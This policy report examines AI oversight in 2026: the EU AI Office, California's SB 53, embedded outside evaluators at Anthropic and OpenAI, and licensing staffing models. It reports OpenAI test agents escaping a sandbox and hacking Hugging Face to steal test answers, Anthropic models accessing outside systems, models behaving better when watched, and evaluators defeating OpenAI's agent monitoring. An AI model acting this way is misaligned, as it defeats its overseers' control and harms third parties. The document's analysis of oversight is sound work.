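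The draft Great American AI Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million, more than Britain appears to spend, but Congress would have to provide the money separately. The bill would also move CAISSI out of NIST and have it license private auditors. The two members had not introduced it by July. It had lost most Democrats' support over a clause overriding state AI laws, and they were trying to pass parts of it separately.

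Trahan is also a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework rather than the security agencies. The Center for American Progress describes it and another new bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address the risks and the government's power to restrict a model.

In November, CAISI's regular allocation was still $10 million. Any of these bills that are not law when the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again in the next one.

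## The European AI Office and California: AI laws enforced by small offices

The European Union and California already had laws on frontier AI in force while Congress was still debating what to do with CAISSI. Neither law requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. The company has to assess the risks, explain how it manages them and report serious incidents, and officials can step in later if something looks wrong. If they do nothing, the model stays on sale, just as Madoff stayed in business while his examiners moved on to other work. A shortage of staff is easy to overlook because no companies are waiting for approval.

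### What the AI Act asks of the most capable models

The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. They must document how they built a model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The provider of such a model must:

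- evaluate it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

A code of practice turns these broad duties into more specific commitments. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies can sign the code or comply with its three chapters another way. A company that signs still makes the most important judgements itself. It writes its own safety framework, sets the limit on acceptable risk, and decides whether its model stays within that limit.

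An official can compare a company's conduct with its framework without knowing much about AI, but arguing that the framework is too lax takes far more expertise. Reviewers at the Minerals Management Service were likewise firmest when they had a written rule.

### The AI Office's powers and how it has used them

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. The Office can now demand documents and information, evaluate a model and require access to it, order a company to fix problems, and impose fines, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Office can evaluate models before release and that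 the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that more than 30 companies had received them (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to 1 September, but that was probably the day the Commission announced them.

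Some questions were about safety. Others were about copyright and training data, and these went especially to companies that had skipped voluntary talks with the Office or had not published the required summary. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. He writes that the requests showed the Office now expected companies to have used the year to prepare.

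By then the Office had a specific reason to worry. In June and July, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test had got onto the internet without permission and broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to steal the test answers. About 700 agents took part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. The Office could not fine anyone until its powers began in August, but it was free to ask questions.

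On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to get their models under control and said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

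The AI Office noticed what was missing from the information OpenAI and Anthropic had sent, which is the best evidence so far that it does not simply defer to companies. But the missing information will also come from the companies. The Office now has the power to test a model directly, much as regulators could have asked the depository about Madoff's shares. None of the enforcement steps reported by early December was a fine, a recall or an official evaluation of a model.

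Legal experts also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all. One difficulty may be that it regulates models offered on the European market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an internal test, and one of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI had not released. If the Act does not cover such tests, the Office lacks legal power over some of the riskiest things a developer does, and hiring more staff would not change that.

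It is too early to blame a shortage of staff for the lack of evaluations. The powers were only four months old, and it makes sense to ask for documents before testing a model. It is also unclear from the enforcement record how many people in the Office could run such a test, though the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Checking the answers from 30 companies takes many more specialists than the few needed to draft similar letters to them, so a shortage would probably show up at that stage first.

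The Office also relies on outsiders to find out about violations. It has opened one channel for complaints from the public, another for businesses that build on general-purpose models, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. These channels can make up for having few inspectors if the Office's staff have time to follow up on the reports.

### Duties that the EU postponed

The AI Act also sets stricter rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire or deciding who gets a loan. These were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

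The Commission had argued that companies could not reasonably comply before the technical standards were ready, and that many countries had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules. The second problem was real. Member states were supposed to name a single point of contact for market surveillance by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission they had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Gao.

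A shortage of standards and authorities delayed the rule, but companies can keep selling the products in the meantime, unlike in a licensing system, where a shortage of staff delays the product. The delay may harm people whom a badly designed system turns down for a job or a loan, and few of them will know that a rule would have protected them. The delay also suited companies that wanted to postpone the expense of complying, so the lack of standards and authorities may not fully explain it.

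Enforcing the rules on time might not have achieved much either. Without standards, each company would have had to guess what compliance meant, and in most countries it would not have known whom to ask. But a government has less reason to prepare to enforce a law if it can postpone the law when it isn't ready. The postponement will have been worthwhile if the authorities are staffed by the end of 2027.

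### What California's law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law does not specify what standards or methods the framework should contain, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research organisation. A company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

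Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must also publish a transparency report. The report describes the model's intended uses and summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators, according to *California's SB 53*, a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum. The law also protects employees who raise safety concerns.

Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send it a summary, usually every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. None of these reports is open to public records requests.

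AI companies send the safety reports required by California law to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), as the state did not create an AI regulator to read them. Cal OES's cybersecurity centre runs a secure portal for the reports and also helps defend the state's computer networks and infrastructure against hackers. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises the law for scattering its functions among existing bodies. The attorney general can sue a company for up to $1 million per violation. Legislators cut that maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

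A company with revenue of $20 billion a year would take in enough to cover California's $1 million fine in about 26 minutes. The EU's 3 percent fine would cost it $600 million, or 11 days' revenue. California's fines could add up over several violations, and a lawsuit also damages a company's reputation, but the California fine alone gives a large developer little reason to worry.

The law, as published on Counsel Stack, requires Cal OES to review incident reports from developers and allows it to review those from the public. For the quarterly risk summaries, the same section only requires the office to set up a way to receive them and keep them confidential. The office could meet its duties under that section without checking whether any summary was accurate.

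### The hack that nobody had to report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, the Cal OES deputy director for homeland security, said that no human had directed the recent break-ins by AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He said the harm reached businesses that were unaware of it (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Yet he also said that the OpenAI attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

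The gap comes from how the law defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes injury or, in the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, major property damage. During drafting, legislators narrowed several categories to cover only incidents that cause harm. Deceptive behaviour by a model can also count, but not during an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. A Cal OES spokesperson said the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

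That is a reasonable aim, because a small office that received every minor security report might miss the important ones. But most people would expect a frontier AI law to cover 700 agents escaping a test and attacking another company. In this case the state had too little legal power and information, and a larger staff at Cal OES would not have received any more reports.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The law had taken effect just over seven months earlier. State senator Scott Wiener believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener has an interest in this argument, since he wrote both bills and was running for Congress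 at the time.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). By mid-November he had sued OpenAI, arguing that its lack of safeguards led to the hack, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*.

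Bonta's case went from an announced investigation to a lawsuit in about three months, which is fast, and a subpoena can force a company to hand over records it would rather withhold. But Bonta began after OpenAI itself had disclosed the hack, so his case does not show that the state can find problems a company has missed or concealed.

### Trust but verify

In November the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a long guide to putting SB 53 into practice. *Trust but Verify* argues that legislators who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for good evidence the harm may come first. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose what they did. Government bodies are then supposed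 to verify the companies' claims.

Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but want California to strengthen the system for evaluating models, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They expect early decisions about which companies the law covers, how much detail a framework needs and which incident reports to examine first to shape California's approach for years. Their advice is also relevant to New York and Illinois, which have adopted similar frameworks.

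Verification is the weak point. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues say the approach gives government bodies the power to verify companies' claims. The critics' account is closer to the text of SB 53. Cal OES can read what a company sends, but the law gives it no power to inspect a laboratory or test a model. The attorney general can demand records, but needs a reason to start looking.

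California can evidently attract people who understand the law well, but it competes for them with the companies it oversees. Michael Chen, one of the guide's writers, has since joined Cal OES. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the group, went to OpenAI.

### What officials have checked

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable | Mainly the company, within the Act's general duties | The company, in its own framework |
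| Official power to test a model | Yes, since August 2026 | None under SB 53 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation |
| Strongest step reported by early December 2026 | Formal requests for information | Lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack |

There is no public evidence that officials in either place have independently tested a company's safety claims about its model. The AI Office has questioned such claims, and Bonta's lawyers may have checked parts of OpenAI's account against the company's records. These steps are better than taking a company's word, but they do not amount to regular checking.

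The absence of fines is therefore not evidence that companies are complying. Cal OES must publish its first annual report on critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027, with the details anonymised and combined. If the report contains few incidents or none, readers will not be able to tell from the count alone whether few occurred, companies failed to report them, or the law's definition excluded them.

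Anthropic's experience shows that a company's honest assurance can be unreliable. Kyla Guru, its cyber threats policy manager, told the August hearing that the company went back through 141,000 test logs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It found three cases in which a mistake had connected a test to the internet and its models had got into real organisations' systems. If a regulator had asked a few months earlier whether this had ever happened, Anthropic would presumably have said no in good faith, because nobody had looked.

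California may soon check companies more systematically. In September Newsom asked for advice on requiring independent bodies to verify companies' safety filings and work inside their laboratories (State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026)). The resulting recommendations, announced on 18 November, go further. The state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)).

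Most of this would need new legislation. Two laws that Newsom signed in September set up a scheme for approving independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that neither law requires a developer to hire a verifier or an auditor. The recommendations would give much of the technical work to these outside bodies. The state would need fewer testers of its own, but it would still need people who could tell whether a verifier had done the job properly. The state's criteria for approving verifiers are due by 1 May 2027.

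## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

California is not alone in wanting private bodies to do the technical checking. Dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Private assessors appeal to governments short of experts because the assessors already employ them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. The Commerce Department's AI testing unit has a regular allocation of $10 million a year. METR may have to spread its money over several years, but it can hire without following civil service pay rules.

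An outside assessor should be more independent than a company's own staff, but how much more depends on who chooses the assessor, who pays, and who controls what gets published. A company that chooses its assessor can replace a strict one with a lenient one. If the company also pays, the assessor has a reason to avoid being replaced. If the company controls publication, the public may never learn that it and the assessor disagreed.

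### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that these arrangements matter comes from Gujarat, where researchers also ran the experiment with extra pollution inspections. The state required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the pollution board. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the bill. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a different system for two years:

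- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool.
- Independent technicians went back to measure a random fifth of the readings again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney smoke. Technicians who took their own measurements found that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from finding more honest people.

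The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants. This was a modest average drop, and it came mostly from the plants that had polluted the most. The plants presumably cut pollution because they expected the board to act on an honest report.

The experiment shows that qualified auditors can produce largely worthless reports when the firms they audit choose and pay them. Because the researchers made all the changes at once, it is unclear how much random assignment or pooled payment would have achieved without the repeat measurements.

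### Why assessors want to be inside the company

Outside testing of AI models used to take place mostly before release. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let other organisations test early versions of its models with their own methods. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, considers testing at that stage too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development and that testing the finished model could not have caught it.

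A company may use a dangerous model internally for months before selling it. Some risks depend on the company's procedures, and nobody can judge from outside whether, for example, its monitoring covers every use of a model. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so assessors want to see its training and ordinary work as well as its test results.

Outside assessors can find problems even during a short stay. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities the company had not known about. One METR employee had done much the same at Anthropic in March.

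### METR at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started. The six team members have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

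Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, as Boero (2026) also emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require narrow redactions. It says it cannot publish all the relevant evidence itself because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to see that evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

These terms followed hard bargaining. Amodei had said evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised something similar. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. They had discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at a rival at the same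 time. The fear is reasonable, since a few details about how a company trains its models could be very valuable to a competitor, but an evaluator may need to cite the same details as evidence of risk.

Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which get less access and have more limited rights to publish. Anthropic's announcement says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company still pays Accenture, but says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the people running the Anthropic contract would still prefer to keep it.

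Outside assessors at AI companies differ from bank supervisors in who is in charge of them. A bank examiner answers to the government, and the bank cannot remove her. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not take away. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors.

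Friendships with company staff can make assessors reluctant to publish something damaging, and Anthropic's lack of a veto doesn't remove that reluctance. METR deserves credit for disclosing the problem, and experts who know nobody at the companies may be hard to find in such a small field.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's assessors. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if the company has released or replaced the model before the report comes out.

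The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with the two OpenAI pilots whose terms are clearest.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected safety tests and past transcripts |
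| What the company can have removed | Sensitive material, through narrow redactions | Confidential information, though not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No company veto | Nothing learned from talking to employees, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

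The last restriction is serious. The Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased research prototype, and if Transluce's staff found a similar problem in such a model, they could not publish it. They could report it to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings, but that helps only if the committee is willing to overrule the company's managers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about these conditions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. However, OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to give them further access. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. It plans to publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

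Apollo has a similar right to explain its limits, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes that right as an essential part of the agreement. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said. Such a right at least stops readers from assuming that the assessor saw everything, though it does not recover the missing evidence.

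METR's work at OpenAI begins with the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for getting good results. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire analyses what happens inside models as they train, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, but an assessor has a conflict of interest if it might sell itself to the company it assesses.

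Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. None of the assessors can read the staff's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said employees help assessors find their blind spots.

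OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, though the details are not final. So far OpenAI has delivered less than Altman promised, but more than any law required.

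### What METR's reviews say about deference

METR had reviewed Anthropic's safety claims for a year before its team started working inside the company, so those reviews offer some evidence of how it treats Anthropic. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The argument rests partly on the claims that the models probably could not hide strong abilities and that monitoring would probably limit the harm if something went wrong.

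In October three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), gave their assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

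So METR accepted the conclusion but not the reasons for it. This difference matters in practice because limited capabilities protect people only until more capable models arrive. A reviewer who simply deferred to the company would probably not have written this, particularly since Anthropic had the right to veto the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say none of their conclusions changed before publication.

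However, the review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal report. The reviewers could judge whether the report's argument was coherent, but they could not repeat the tests or look for incidents the report left out, so they had to rely on Anthropic for the underlying facts. One published review also cannot show how Anthropic would have used its veto if METR had concluded that the risk was high.

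An earlier review shows that assessors can find flaws in a company's evidence just by reading its documents. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too crudely worded to prove much. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on that evidence alone. It agreed because other evidence, including METR's own tests, had since shown that the model could not do such research.

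The more recent work used much deeper access, and METR did more than approve Anthropic's report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold by July.

Readers have little chance to check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. The public therefore has to trust METR's account of that evidence, rather than relying only on the company's.

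METR agreed with the company's overall conclusion in all of these reviews. A good assessor would do the same if the risk was low, so the agreement is weak evidence either way. METR's criticism is better evidence, and suggests it is willing to embarrass a company that gives it access. Nobody yet knows what would happen if an assessor told a company that a profitable model was too dangerous to release. Because these arrangements are voluntary, the company could ignore the advice and could also end the assessor's access.

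### Licensing the assessors

Several proposals would take some of these choices away from the companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, assign them to AI companies, and pay them with fees collected from those companies. The paper argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so the government should oversee private auditors instead of doing all the technical work itself.

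This is close to the system that worked in Gujarat, since the company would neither choose its auditor nor pay it directly. But the fee scheme is opt-in, whereas audits were mandatory for the Gujarat plants. Companies confident of a good result would have the most reason to join, and those with something to hide could stay out unless customers, insurers or the law demanded an audit.

Under the draft Great American AI Act, the Commerce Department's testing unit would license independent verification organisations, and frontier companies would have to use one. They would not have to follow its recommendations, according to Transformer. Licensing should keep out wholly incompetent firms. But if companies could choose among the licensed organisations, they could pick the most agreeable auditor, much as oil companies in the Gulf called one district office after another until an engineer said yes.

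### Checking the checkers

Someone in government must still be able to tell a good audit from a bad one. The Gujarat case suggests that this takes far fewer people than doing every audit, because technicians there repeated only a fifth of the readings. An auditor who falsified ten readings would have had an 89 percent chance of having at least one measured again. An agency with a handful of skilled testers could therefore keep many more private auditors honest, as long as it chose its checks at random and could act on what it found.

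A pollution reading, however, has a right answer that a second technician can measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that most questions about AI risk do. Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of auditing, because companies do not make standardised claims that anyone can cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. If two competent assessors can disagree about the same evidence, a repeat check will not show whether either was careless or too friendly with the company. Cotra would prefer more of the evidence to be public so that other researchers could debate it.

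Some claims are already easy to recheck, such as how many employees gave a certain survey answer or whether monitoring covers every internal use of a model. An agency could start with those while researchers work on the harder ones. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access (EconoTimes).

Assigning assessors at random would also be difficult with so few of them. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a rule against working at two companies at once would leave fewer to choose from. A new licensing office would probably try to hire from the same organisations, since they employ many of the people who know how to judge an audit. Each hire would leave the private assessors with one fewer expert.

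## Would a short-staffed AI licensing body approve, delay or refuse?

Proposals to license AI differ in what officials would decide. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, found that some would license the training of a model, some its release, and some the company itself. A bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have licensed only companies that exceeded set thresholds for both users and sales. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT, so a rule like that can miss an important company.

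The most sweeping current bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal body has rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, companies would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The head of the new department could decide which systems count as "advanced", according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. The bill has little chance in the present Congress, and moderate Democrats may not support it in the next one.

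Other bills would instead allow deployment by default. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill reproduced on congress.wiki, would let a company deploy a model as long as it met certain duties, and would fine it at least $1 million a day if it did not. A more recent Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Under that draft, a company could presumably deploy a model unless an official blocked it in time.

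### An invented office with 20 reviewers

Suppose a licensing office receives 12 applications a year and needs 600 reviewer-days to review each one fully. It has 20 reviewers, who each work 200 days a year. These figures are invented, but they show how the default rule works. The office has 4,000 reviewer-days to spend, so each year it can complete

4,000 ÷ 600 = 6.7 full reviews

and leaves 5.3 undone. It would need 36 reviewers to keep up.

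If applications are approved whenever the office doesn't respond, it could fully review 6.7 of the 12 and let the rest through unread, or give all 12 about 56 percent of a full review. With partial reviews, AI reviewers might drop the hardest tests first, as patent examiners cut back on the slowest kind of objection when they had less time. The office would still look more responsible than if it had left some files unread.

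If silence means waiting, the undone applications pile up.

| End of year | Applications waiting | Time needed to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 0.8 years |
| 2 | 10.7 | 1.6 years |
| 3 | 16 | 2.4 years |

Hiring 16 more reviewers at that point would only stop the backlog from growing. To clear the backlog within a year, the office would need another 48 people for that year.

A queue this long probably couldn't last in AI. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 in late June 2026 and had released Astra by 9 September, so a model that waited 2.4 years would be obsolete before anyone reviewed it. Some companies would withdraw old applications, which would shorten the queue without the regulator deciding on them. Others would press politicians for deadlines. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's experience suggests that such pressure can speed up an agency even while it is losing staff.

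### The reviewer's own risk

A reviewer also has to think about what each decision could cost her. If she cares only about blame, she approves a model when

chance of harm × blame for harm < blame for delay

If the chance of harm is 2 percent and the blame for it would be 100, in arbitrary units, an official's expected blame for approving the model is 2. She approves it if a delay would bring her blame of 5, but not if a delay would bring only 1. This calculation doesn't include the number of colleagues she has, so a shortage of staff does not by itself determine whether she approves or delays.

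Staffing matters because a review changes the regulator's estimate of the chance of harm. Suppose 2 percent of models are dangerous, and a full review catches nine in ten of those and never fails a safe one. A model that passes has about a 0.2 percent chance of being dangerous. Whether the blame for delay is 5 or 1, she approves models that pass and refuses models that fail. If she has no time for the review, she still puts every model's chance of being dangerous at 2 percent, and she either approves them all or delays them all, depending on whose blame she fears more.

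The formula also points to a problem that hiring more reviewers would not solve. An official can lose her job only once, so a disaster that killed a million people might harm her career little more than one that killed a thousand. If the blame she faces stops growing as the harm grows, she will give too little weight to the risk of a very rare catastrophe.

Nobody knows the real percentage, either. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) compares AI with medicines, where reviewers usually know what can go wrong and have statistical methods for estimating how often it will. Liver damage, for example, is a known danger that doctors can measure and count. An earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), makes the point with a simple insurance model that adds up the costs of all bad events. If an insurer expects three storms a year at an average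 cost of $2 million, it expects to pay $6 million. For the worst AI accidents, officials have no good record of either the frequency or the average cost.

### Reasons to expect approval

The companies hold most of the evidence. A drug regulator sees clinical trial results at about the same time as the manufacturer, but Carpenter and Ezell note that AI developers are often reluctant to share information about their models and may not write down all their internal tests. They contrast this with banking, where American agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022 and received hundreds of indicators from each large institution every quarter. An AI reviewer with less information and less time would have to accept more of the developer's claims without checking them.

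*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how this can turn into capture. Officials who know they lack expertise ask for help from people who have it, and in AI those people mostly work for the dominant companies. According to the paper, fast innovation and concentrated resources add to the danger. An understaffed office can ask for help without being captured, but it would struggle to notice if the companies used that help to steer policy in their favor.

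Hiring would be difficult too. Guha and colleagues doubt that the government could recruit, train and keep enough technical people to write licensing criteria and apply them. Drug companies hired away the FDA's new reviewers by paying them more, and AI companies could presumably do the same. Losing experts can lead to a backlog rather than approvals, as it did at the Environmental Protection Agency, but it also leaves reviewers less able to argue with an applicant who presses for an answer.

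Companies also change AI models after release by retraining them, connecting them to new tools or altering their safeguards, so officials have to decide which changes need a new licence. If each of the 12 models in the invented example had three major updates a year, and each update took 100 reviewer-days to assess, the workload would rise from 7,200 to 10,800 reviewer-days. The FDA has experimented with approving a manufacturer's plan for future changes in advance. This saves work, but Guha and colleagues warn that it may not suit general-purpose models, because these have no fixed use to test against.

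A short-staffed office might approve models on condition that the company finishes testing them later. Such promises have a poor record in medicine. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. Guha and colleagues describe a sample of clinical trials in which almost 55 percent broke federal reporting rules. Officials could have imposed fines of thousands of dollars a day but avoided doing so. Conditional approval would work only if the office kept some reviewers free to follow up with the companies.

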